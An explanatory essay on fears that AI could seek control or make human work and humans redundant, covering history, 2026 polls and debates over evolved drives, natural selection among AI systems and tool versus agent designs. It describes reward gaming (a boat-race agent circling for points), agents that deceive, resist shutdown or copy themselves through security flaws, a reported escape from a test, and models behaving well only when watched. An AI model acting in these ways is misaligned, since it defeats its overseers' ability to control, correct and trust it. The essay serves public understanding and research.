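# Whether AI could seek world domination or make human work and humans redundant

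## What do people fear when they fear that AI will take over?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people do with their minds, such as planning, translating or recognising a face. The fear that machines will "take over" is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler described it in a newspaper in 1863, and it has returned with many advances in automation since. It entered everyday politics after 2022, when the American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in ordinary prose. By October 2026, about eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

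One respondent in that survey, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks running day and night along the interstate. He also mentioned *Terminator*, the film in which robots come back and kill everybody. These worries are predictions about different things, and they often come with a third, that people will end up with no role at all. The usual reassurance that machines are tools with no vanity or wish for power addresses only the *Terminator* worry, because a self-driving truck could put a driver out of work without having either.

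### Three separate claims

Takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against people's will. Several conditions must hold for this to happen. An AI system must have an aim that its makers and users did not intend or would not accept. Control over people, or over what they depend on, must help it reach that aim. It must be able to get that control while people resist, and people must fail to notice or stop it in time. A sceptic needs to show only that one of these conditions fails, but must show this for every powerful system anybody builds, because one exception could be enough. None of the conditions requires the machine to be conscious, hate anyone, or be good at manual work.

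The claim that machines will do all paid work has different requirements. Machines must be able to perform every task customers pay for, including tasks nobody has thought of yet, and do it for less than a person could live on. Customers must not care whether a human does the job, which is doubtful for priests and footballers and perhaps for nurses, and the law must let machines do it. Machines don't need aims of their own to replace workers, since combine harvesters have none and still replaced farm labourers. Most of what people dread would also happen if machines took only three quarters of paid work and wages for the rest collapsed, even though the literal claim would still be false.

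Another fear is that people will no longer be needed for anything. Much of what people need from each other is unpaid, such as bringing up children, keeping a friend company or sitting on a jury. People in power also need everyone else, because governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms depend on staff and customers. Machines would have to fill all of these roles for people to become unneeded. The extreme version of this fear would be hard to bring about, because children need their parents whatever happens to the economy. A narrower version, in which nobody with power needs most of the population, is much easier to imagine and probably more alarming.

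Each claim could come true without the others. If an AI system gained control of a country's computer networks and weapons while robots were still clumsy, it would need people to run the power stations and repair the cables, so it would have a reason to keep them working. If machines did every paid job and always obeyed their owners, nobody would earn a wage, even though no machine had taken control.

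Losing paid work does not make people unneeded. Retired people and small children earn nothing, but their families do not think of them as surplus. It is also possible to be paid without being needed, for example if a government guaranteed everyone a job by law while machines did all the work that mattered. One development may still make another more likely, since a population without wages has less to bargain with. But that causal link needs its own argument, and evidence for one fear is not automatically evidence for the others.

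### Where the fears come from

Butler's letter, "Darwin among the Machines", appeared in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals, with humans as their breeders, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In the letter, machines gain ground without rebelling, because people spend their lives tending them. Since the machines would depend on people, Butler expected them to treat people kindly. He nevertheless proposed, perhaps not wholly seriously, that every machine be destroyed immediately.

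The idea of a revolt came with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which also introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. A factory makes artificial workers, and its director promises that goods will soon cost nothing and that people will be free of toil. The robots take over the work. Human births then stop, as though people had become superfluous. Finally the robots rise and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. All three fears appear in the play in sequence, which may be one reason people have had trouble separating them since. The robots resent their masters only after one of the factory's scientists alters them to be more like human beings, a plot device that later writers dropped.

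In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred his listeners to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. His argument did not depend on the machines resenting humans, and he did not explain why they would use their superiority to take control.

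Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave one reason for concern in a 1960 article in *Science*. He warned that if people start a machine they cannot easily interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The danger he described was that a machine would obey a badly stated order, as in folk tales where a wish is granted literally and ruins the person who made it. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, added the possibility that machines could improve rapidly. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first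 ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The worry about work has a separate history among economists. David Ricardo had believed that machinery benefited every class, but he retracted this in a chapter added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* (1821). Suppose, for example, that a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on supporting labour and makes £2,000 profit. One year he sets half his workers to building a machine. He then owns the machine and takes his usual £2,000, but he has only £5,500 left to spend on labour the next year. His profit is unchanged, and the workers whom the other £7,500 used to support have no employer. Ricardo concluded that machinery could raise a country's net income and at the same time "render the population redundant". He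 did not want to discourage machines, partly because he thought capital would move abroad. He also expected part of the harm to fade, as cheaper goods left owners with more to save and invest.

John Maynard Keynes expected the same process to turn out well after a difficult transition. In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), he used the term "technological unemployment" for what happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he called it a temporary phase. He predicted that within a hundred years people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and might work fifteen hours a week. He was fairly calm about the end of most work. He worried much more about the loss of purpose, because centuries of habit had trained ordinary people to strive and they would have to find something to do with their freedom.

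In March 1964 a committee of American academics and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. *The Triple Revolution* claimed that computers, combined with self-regulating machines, would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. Since most families received their income through a job, the committee asked for a guaranteed income as a right. Unemployment in the United States was a little over 5 per cent that year, and by 1969 it had fallen to about 3.5 per cent. The forecast was wrong for its own decade at least, and people have cited it ever since as a reason to doubt new ones. That is a fair reason for caution, though computers can now write letters and programs, which those of 1964 could not.

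### What the polls measure

The clearest figures on fears about work come from Pew Research Center (2026), which asked Americans in two different years whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference "over the next 20 years". Of 3,488 adults who answered between 22 and 28 June 2026, 71 per cent said fewer, up from 64 per cent in August 2024, and only 5 per cent said more. The later survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the overall change is too large to be sampling noise. The rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 per cent, as McClain and Park (2026) noted in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. People who expect fewer jobs do not necessarily expect AI to replace all human work.

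British answers look gloomier, partly because of how the question was worded. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April. Of these, 57 per cent chose the statement that "AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment", 17 per cent chose the alternative that AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminated, and 26 per cent said "don't know". Neither statement described a modest net loss of jobs. Employers were less pessimistic, with 37 per cent of the 506 in the study expecting widespread unemployment. On a separate question, 22 per cent of the public thought that jobs would disappear fast enough to cause civil unrest.

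People are also less worried for themselves than for the country. In a Quinnipiac University telephone survey of 1,397 American adults in March 2026, 70 per cent expected AI to reduce job opportunities (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, 2026). Only 30 per cent feared that it would make their own job obsolete, though that was up from 21 per cent a year earlier (Government Technology, *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*, 2026).

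Poll results vary far more when the question is about survival. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 per cent of Americans were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The poll surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. Two weeks earlier, the research firm Public First had asked 2,064 American adults online, on behalf of the news site Politico, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, or 63 per cent in total. In an October poll for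 ABC News and the *Washington Post*, the polling company Ipsos asked Americans to grade a list of risks, and 33 per cent called human extinction a "high risk", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

These numbers are consistent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it without considering it a high risk. The 73 per cent therefore measures how many people think the possibility is worth worrying about, not how likely they think it is.

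The autumn surveys also came after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems, and after a researcher at Anthropic, a rival company, publicly resigned over the danger of extinction. In an Ipsos poll for Reuters, 69 per cent of 1,277 American adults had followed reports of AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

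The news cannot be the whole explanation, since an older survey found an equally high figure. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov questioned 1,001 people for an advocacy group that favours caution, and about three in four thought that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, as Axios reported in *Exclusive poll* (2023). Yet in the same year only 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives said they were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the liberal figure had risen to 61 per cent, while the conservative figure was 44. Liberals have therefore become more afraid, but the choice of question can also change the result by thirty points.

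Pollsters seldom ask people directly whether they fear being unneeded. The closest question in the ABC and *Washington Post* survey was about dependence on AI. Sixty-two per cent of respondents saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, almost as many as the 65 per cent who saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing.

None of the survival questions specified who would do the harm. Someone who feared terrorists with an AI-designed virus and someone who feared a machine revolt could both tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. When the interviewers made people choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults between 16 and 18 September. Respondents to that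 survey could report both worries. Most feared that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more feared that people would use it to harm others. Most respondents therefore worry about takeover in the strict sense when they consider it separately, but only a minority worry about it more than human misuse.

### What it means for a machine to act alone and to have a goal

The "autonomous agents" of these surveys are mostly built around language models. A language model is an AI system that produces text and can direct other software. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, which together turn a passage of text into a prediction of the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). Developers start with random numbers and have the model predict the next word in passages from books and web pages. After each prediction, an automatic procedure shifts each number slightly in the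 direction that would have made the correct word more likely. After an enormous quantity of text, the predictions become good enough for the model to continue a legal argument, a chess game or a computer program, even though nobody writes the rules of grammar or chess into it.

A model at this stage continues text, which is different from answering a question helpfully, so developers train it further with feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their marks, and the procedure adjusts the language model's numbers to favour answers that score well. A computer can check sums and programs and give the mark itself. Engineers call this mark a reward, but it is only a number that determines how the model's own numbers are adjusted.

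Training of this kind strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which may not be what the developers intended. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players but never finished the race. A gap between what a system aims at and what its makers or users want it to aim at is called misalignment.

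An AI agent is an AI system that receives an objective and takes many steps towards it by itself, using other software. It is usually a language model running in a loop. A user types an objective, such as finding and repairing a fault in a program. The model produces a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result as text. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the loop reaches a limit. The user chooses the objective but none of the steps, whereas a tool acts only when somebody uses it and only as that person directs.

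The "goal" of such a system can mean the objective in the user's message, the reward that shaped the model during training, or the outcome towards which its behaviour tends. Arguments about takeover depend on the last meaning. All three differed in the boat race, where the researchers wanted a win, the reward was based on points, and the boat went round in circles. A practical test for a goal in behaviour is to put an obstacle in the system's way. If it finds another route to the same result, and does so again with a different obstacle, then treating that result as its goal will predict what it does next.

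The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in "Intentional Systems" (1971) that the best way to predict a chess computer's moves is to assume that it is trying to win. The prediction works whether or not the computer feels anything. Chess also illustrates the distinction between final and instrumental goals, which is central to much of the dispute about AI takeover. Checkmate is the program's final goal, which it aims at for its own sake. Capturing the opponent's queen is an instrumental goal, which it aims at because it helps to bring about checkmate.

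The comparison with chess has a weakness. A chess program has one final goal, set by its programmers, whereas a language model can take on very different objectives and manners from one conversation to the next, depending on the text it is given. Its developers cannot simply look up its goals in the billions of numbers that make up the model. It may have several goals that conflict, or none that lasts longer than a single task.

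## Would a machine that never evolved want to dominate?

Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, but he did not explain why they would want to. Several well-known scientists think nobody has explained it since. They attribute the human desire for power to evolution, which machines did not go through.

### The argument from evolved drives

Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

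1. Human beings wish to dominate others because natural selection gave their ancestors that wish.
2. AI systems are not products of natural selection.
3. So AI systems will lack the wish to dominate.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In his account, natural selection, which is a competition, left humans with reasoning "bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources". Pinker attributes those goals to a circuit in the brain of one kind of primate and sees no reason to expect them in every intelligent system. He has said that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

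Neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI methods, made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They compared intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but do not make it want to. As evidence, they cited other intelligent species. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear ranking, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and again it is the males who sometimes fight. Zador and LeCun concluded that the pursuit of dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

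Male and female elephants differ greatly in their interest in rank but presumably little in intelligence, which suggests that intelligence alone doesn't create a desire to dominate. But male elephants fight because they gain something by winning, and a machine might also be in a position to gain something from control.

In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, Whitby (2000) answered Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who held that machines with superior intelligence would end up ruling. Whitby pointed out that the cleverest people do not rule human societies, so intelligence cannot be enough to gain power. Ruling also takes great effort and knowledge about the world that is hard to acquire, and he wondered why robots would go to the trouble. He suggested that the assumption that they would might be only a "projection of human motives". *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper, similarly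 objects that much speculation about AI treats an engineered system as though it had the goals of an evolved animal.

Even if natural selection gave humans a wish to dominate, it does not follow that a machine that never evolved would lack such a wish. Birds can fly because of natural selection, but aeroplanes also fly, and they did not evolve. The argument needs a further premise, that only natural selection can produce a wish to dominate or behaviour that amounts to one.

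The argument does refute anyone who, like Warwick, reasons from intelligence alone. Anyone who expects a machine to seek power has to say where that aim would come from. A programmer could build it in deliberately, as Whitby concedes, though he counts that as a problem of human malevolence. A model could pick it up from human writing. AI systems might undergo natural selection, in which case the second premise is false. A machine with no drive to dominate might also seek power because it is useful for reaching some unrelated goal.

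### Can engineers build in submission?

LeCun has gone further and claimed that engineers will build in a drive to submit. Harrison Dupré, in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, quotes tweets that LeCun posted as Meta's chief AI scientist. In them, LeCun asked why people should feel threatened by leading clever machines, when leaders in politics, business and the army already have advisers cleverer than they are. Evolution gave humans drives to dominate and to submit, he wrote, and AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

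The critics whom Harrison Dupré quotes objected to his picture of human society, which one of them likened to the pseudoscience once used to justify slavery. His claim about machines has different problems, the first being that it implies something that never evolved can have a drive. If engineers can make a machine submissive, a different engineer, or an accident of training, could give it a different drive.

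"Hardwired" is also a misleading word, because developers cannot at present write a drive into a language model. They can only reward behaviour, and the result can stray as far from their intention as it did in the boat race. Suppose a company rewards a model for deferring to people. The model may learn to do as people ask, or it may learn to produce whatever pleases the person rating its answers. These look much the same in ordinary use, and lead to different behaviour only when the model could do something its user would dislike without the user finding out.

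LeCun's comparison with advisers shows that being cleverer than one's boss does not guarantee replacing him, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the usual supports of authority are missing. A president's adviser wants a salary, fears prison and cannot make ten thousand copies of herself. Even so, advisers have sometimes overthrown the leaders they served.

A perfectly obedient machine would obey a dictator or a thief as readily as anyone else. Zador and LeCun accept this in their Scientific American article, where they imagine armies of intelligent robots fighting a third world war under human command and write that people would have only themselves to blame.

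### Ambition learned from human writing

Language models learn from human writing, and a good deal of it is about wanting power, including *Macbeth*, politicians' memoirs, advice on getting ahead of colleagues, and a century of stories about robots that turn on their makers. To predict the next line of a usurper's speech, a model has to produce what a usurper would say. A machine that never evolved can therefore still pick up, through human writing, drives that evolution gave to people.

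The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry describes this process in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, although he is on the reassuring side of the debate. He thinks that when a language model appears to deceive or blackmail someone, it is mostly continuing a story. The people who wrote its training text had foibles and inner demons, so the model produces deceit in situations where a person might well do so. He cites Séb Krier, who works at Google and has observed that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it will profess undying love in a romance novel.

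In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concludes that AI has no real desires behind its apparent goals or deception. He describes an animal's goals as lasting drives that stay the same across situations and belong to a creature bent on preserving itself, while a program's "goals" are narrow targets that change with the context. He applies the same reasoning to deception. A moth with false markings on its wings has no idea what it is doing, but the deception serves a function because the moth's genes spread if it works. Boudry argues that once a company has released a language model, nothing about the model's future depends on whether it fools anyone.

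That distinction may not matter much to the person affected. If an AI agent connected to a real email account is given text that reads like the story of a scheming employee, and it continues the story, it may send a real email. Boudry grants that the appearance of deception can be "worrying enough" for this reason. A takeover also depends on what machines do, and it would be just as bad if it began as an imitation.

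Imitating human writing is less likely to give a model the steady ambition that a takeover would need. A character in a story lasts about as long as the text that prompted it, and a thousand copies of a model with different instructions may produce a thousand characters with nothing in common. Human writing also contains a great deal of kindness, loyalty and scruple, which a model can imitate just as well. However, developers train models to keep the same character across conversations because customers want a reliable assistant, and any aims that came with that character would be equally persistent.

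### Could AI systems evolve after all?

Some critics reject the premise that AI stands outside natural selection, which can occur without genes. In 1970 the American biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: members of a population differ in their traits (variation), some survive and reproduce more than others because of those differences (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in these traits (heredity). Where all three hold, traits that help their bearers reproduce will become more common.

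Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development meets these conditions. Companies build many different systems, and their customers adapt them to different jobs. Firms copy the designs that do well and drop the ones that do badly, and each new design inherits much from earlier ones. Small advantages then compound quickly. Suppose two designs of AI agent start out equally common, and firms copy one 10 per cent more often than the other each time they renew their systems. After fifty rounds, the favoured design outnumbers its rival by about 117 to 1 (1.1^50), even if nobody wants that outcome or notices it.

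Hendrycks expects competition to favour unscrupulous designs. In his speculative illustration, one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its own agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent can do everything the first can and some other profitable things, so it wins business over time. Competition also weakens supervision. After an agent has written good advertisements for a year, the firm stops giving it detailed instructions and lets it plan the next campaign, and later perhaps gives it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Firms that hold back lose ground to those that don't. Eventually the most influential agents deceive people, gather power and keep themselves from being switched off, although no one set out to build such agents. Hendrycks thinks the competitive pressure behind this story is real. He concludes that one careful developer is not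 enough, because less careful ones would outcompete it.

The same arithmetic can also favour docile machines. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Because people killed dogs that attacked them, or kept them from breeding, many breeds became meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish. If a power-hungry design and its rival started in equal numbers, and firms copied the power-hungry one 10 per cent less often, after fifty rounds there would be 194 copies of the rival for each power-hungry one. On their reading, Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the minimal definition to show that AI evolves, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody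 chooses the survivors.

Boudry and Friederich treat the difference between evolution and design as a matter of degree. They use a scheme from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which ranks evolving populations on several scales by how closely they resemble the textbook case of evolution. AI differs from that case in several ways. AI companies borrow freely from one another, whereas animals inherit mostly from their parents. Engineers sometimes start afresh, while living things change mostly by small steps. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and people decide which systems to release. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that test today's AI is more domesticated than the house cat, which mostly chooses its own mates.

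A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. The argument therefore depends on what customers, companies and governments select for. Boudry and Friederich point to industries in which competition made products safer. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much less dangerous, partly because regulators insist on safety and partly because passengers avoid airlines with a bad record. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt it. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although some early critics had expected competition to lower its safety standards.

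AI differs from aircraft in ways that Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. It has far more uses, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few known kinds of failure, and engineers understand much less of what goes on inside it. They reply that farmers bred animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The reply is fair up to a point, but people notice when a dog bites or an aeroplane crashes, whereas customers may not notice when an AI deceives them, and so cannot punish the deceit.

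Boudry and Friederich consider whether a clever enough machine could work out what its makers were selecting for and hide everything else. They answer that it would already have to be selfish to want to hide anything, so natural selection has not explained where the selfishness came from. This works as an answer to Hendrycks. It does not apply to a machine that got its aims in some other way, such as by imitation, and they do not claim that it does.

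Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on humans continuing to guide the selection of AI systems. Domestic animals that escape and breed on their own go feral. Similarly, if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied and competed for computing time and money, selection would be blind again. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger, since the survivors would tend to be those that resisted being switched off.

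### The 2026 exchange on evolvable AI

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in *PNAS*, the journal of the American National Academy of Sciences. They distinguish "breeder" conditions, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" conditions, in which selection arises in an open environment and nobody is in charge. The difference is much like that between domesticated and feral animals. They think AI research is drifting towards ecosystem conditions.

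Two programs illustrate the terms. In Tierra, small computer programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, without a person judging them. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites, but Tierra runs inside a sealed environment. In the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code to produce offspring. Müller and his co-authors cite it as a step towards the ecosystem. Boudry disagrees. He sees it as the breeding of unusually inventive agents, because an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its score in programming tests that people chose.

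The main disagreement is about what happens when people select for intelligence. Farmers selected for milk or crop size, which didn't affect who was in control. AI developers select for mental ability, which gave people control over other animals. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, issued by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute where Szathmáry works, such selection will make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to escape. Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and that although these computers now beat every grandmaster, they are as easy to switch off as ever.

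Chess is a weak test of the point because, as Boudry and Friederich wrote, a chess program has no conception of what it is, how people trained it or how it affects the world. Developers have strong reasons to build systems with this knowledge, since they would be more useful, and such a system could at least represent its own off switch. That would make it harder to control if it had some reason to escape. But the knowledge would not give it that reason, so Boudry's separation of ability from motive still holds.

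The two sides also differ over who the breeders are. Some companies publish the numbers that make up a model, so anyone can download and alter it. Müller and his colleagues argue that even if the company selects for docility, later users may select for addictiveness or the ability to evade filters, and that with so many people altering models, the process resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners, most of them without a plan, bred the animals and crops we have today. Many breeders with different aims should make it less likely that one selfish type emerges everywhere. He accepts that bad actors will breed harmful systems, but says the harm then comes from human intentions. He is right about the source of the harm, but a program that criminals have bred to evade detection is still hard to detect.

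Boudry condensed his case into a commentary that *PNAS* published in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in the same journal with *Reply to Boudry*, arguing that even breeding under full human control can go wrong, because breeders can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour and will miss rare disasters. A simple calculation supports their concern. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. A service that handles a million requests a day could have that perfect test record and still fail about 300 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which may not hold if the system can recognise a test.

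Boudry concedes that selecting by outward behaviour carries some risk, but repeats that breeders have always worked that way. An unnoticed flaw in a dog, however, could hurt only a few people at worst. How reassuring the precedent is depends on how much damage a single AI failure could do, and we cannot learn that from the history of breeding.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers, in one case by exploiting security flaws. They say this behavior did not result from evolution, but that self-copying would let evolution begin without human breeders. Attempts at control could then backfire, they argue. Just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply, deleting rogue AI copies would leave those best at avoiding deletion.

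Boudry agrees with this last argument, and even thinks it plausible that self-replicating AI will get loose at some point, by accident or through malice. He doubts that this would end the world, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without catastrophe. He also expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. These comparisons are somewhat reassuring, but a parasite that kills every host usually dies with them, whereas a machine with its own supply of electricity would not depend on humans in that way. Boudry notes that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but treats this as an exception because those animals had no clever allies.

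### Where the two sides agree, and what would settle the rest

Boudry and the Hungarian institute agree that blind selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous, and that such machines would not need to want anything in the human sense. The institute gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence, and Boudry likewise writes that a virus can do great harm without wanting to kill anyone. Both hold that humans still control which AI systems get built and released, and Boudry supports the institute's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly describes present language models as essentially helpful and agents with the power to replicate as potentially dangerous.

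Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about urgency. They want governments to act on the worst outcome that serious experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this kind of precaution has done harm before, as when fear of radiation kept countries burning coal, though he allows that irreversible catastrophes may deserve a stricter rule. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to check how close AI has come to evolving on its own. For any AI agent, they would check whether it can start new copies of itself, whether its memories, instructions or code pass to those copies, whether the copies can change, whether something in their surroundings rewards some versions over others, and whether they have access to the outside world through browsers, rented computers or robots. Most of these properties are harmless alone, but an agent that had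 all of them and could pay for its own computing would be close to what Boudry calls feral.

It would also help to know how long such copies last. A program that copies itself once in a laboratory has met only part of Lewontin's heredity condition. The view of Müller and his colleagues would gain support if a population of copies survived for months on computers whose owners had not agreed to host it, and if later copies avoided removal better than earlier ones. If security teams routinely cleared such copies within days, Boudry's comparison with computer viruses would look sound.

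The effect of breeding on deceit is harder to establish. Boudry observes that companies retrain models that deceive and that newer models score better on tests of good behaviour. He calls this domestication working as it should. But the scores would also improve if training had taught models to behave well only when they might be watched. To tell whether models had become less deceptive or had only learned to behave well under observation, researchers would have to examine their internal workings or observe them in situations the models could not distinguish from real use.

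## Are AI systems tools, or do they act on their own?

People who argue that AI wants nothing usually also claim that it does nothing when nobody is using it. Boudry writes that without a question to answer, AI systems will "just sit there impassively until the end of time", and he quotes the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, who expects the same even of a superintelligent machine. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, published in Scientific American in 2018, Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington argued that AI systems have "no will of their own", since people set their goals and check their results, and that an AI is no more likely to turn against us than your hand is to slap you.

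Domingos also observed that AI programs, unlike ordinary ones, have a lot of freedom in how they reach a goal. That makes the comparison to a hand doubtful, because a hand does not work out how to do what its owner wants.

The claim mixes three properties: starting only on request, pursuing one objective over many steps, and keeping aims from one task to the next. A system can have some of these without the others, and current systems have them to different degrees.

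A language model by itself starts only on request, since nothing happens until a program feeds it text. But the request need not come from a person who is paying attention. A timer can send it every morning, an incoming email can trigger it, or another AI system can issue it. If a firm connects an agent to its complaints inbox in January, the agent may still be answering customers in June without any further decision by the firm. The need for a request also offers little protection against what a system does after receiving one.

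A chatbot that answers a question and stops hardly pursues anything. An AI agent does, by definition.

Current systems are weakest at keeping aims between tasks. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so the next conversation starts with only the text the software supplies. Many products now save notes about a user or a project and load them into the next session, so an unfinished objective can carry over. Tendencies from training also carry over, including the consistent character that developers give their assistants.

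### The proposal to build only tools

If the danger comes from AI acting on its own, developers could build systems that don't. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a Californian research group. He thought the group had simply assumed that any advanced AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which starts from Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and nothing in the program's design would lead it to trick anyone into taking the first.

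Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two-step programs that differ only in the second step. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a set of data. The tool then explains that action to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the second step, they can have the program explain the action instead of carrying it out, and he believed that nearly all software allowed this. He called it a category error to say that a program of this kind "wants" anything.

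Karnofsky also answered several objections. Some people thought a tool would have to act to gather data. He replied that it could take its data as given and recommend collecting more. Others expected people to build agents anyway, to gain power over rivals. He thought this called for security measures to stop those people, and that theories of how to make an agent friendly would not help, since anyone reckless enough to build one for that purpose would ignore them.

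Readers of Karnofsky's proposal objected that a tool is easy to turn into an agent, because anyone who has the calculation can add an instruction to carry it out. Language models have made this easier. They have also weakened his premise, because no programmer wrote a step in which the model lists and scores its options, so users have no such list to read. Developers can still separate a model's text from the software that acts on it, for example by requiring a person to approve each command, but this works only as well as the person understands the command.

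In 2016 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools, partly because people are slow. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a person takes up a fraction *f* of the time needed for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*f* times as fast. If a person accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, even an infinitely fast machine would only double the system's speed, and a rival without the person would win the trades. People can also become a source of error. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, Gwern writes, teams increasingly won because the humans on the other side had made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

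Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can decide which data to examine, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a problem will learn more from the same resources than one limited to what its users provide. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear needs fewer patients, on average, than one with a fixed size. An agent can also choose only to answer questions, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

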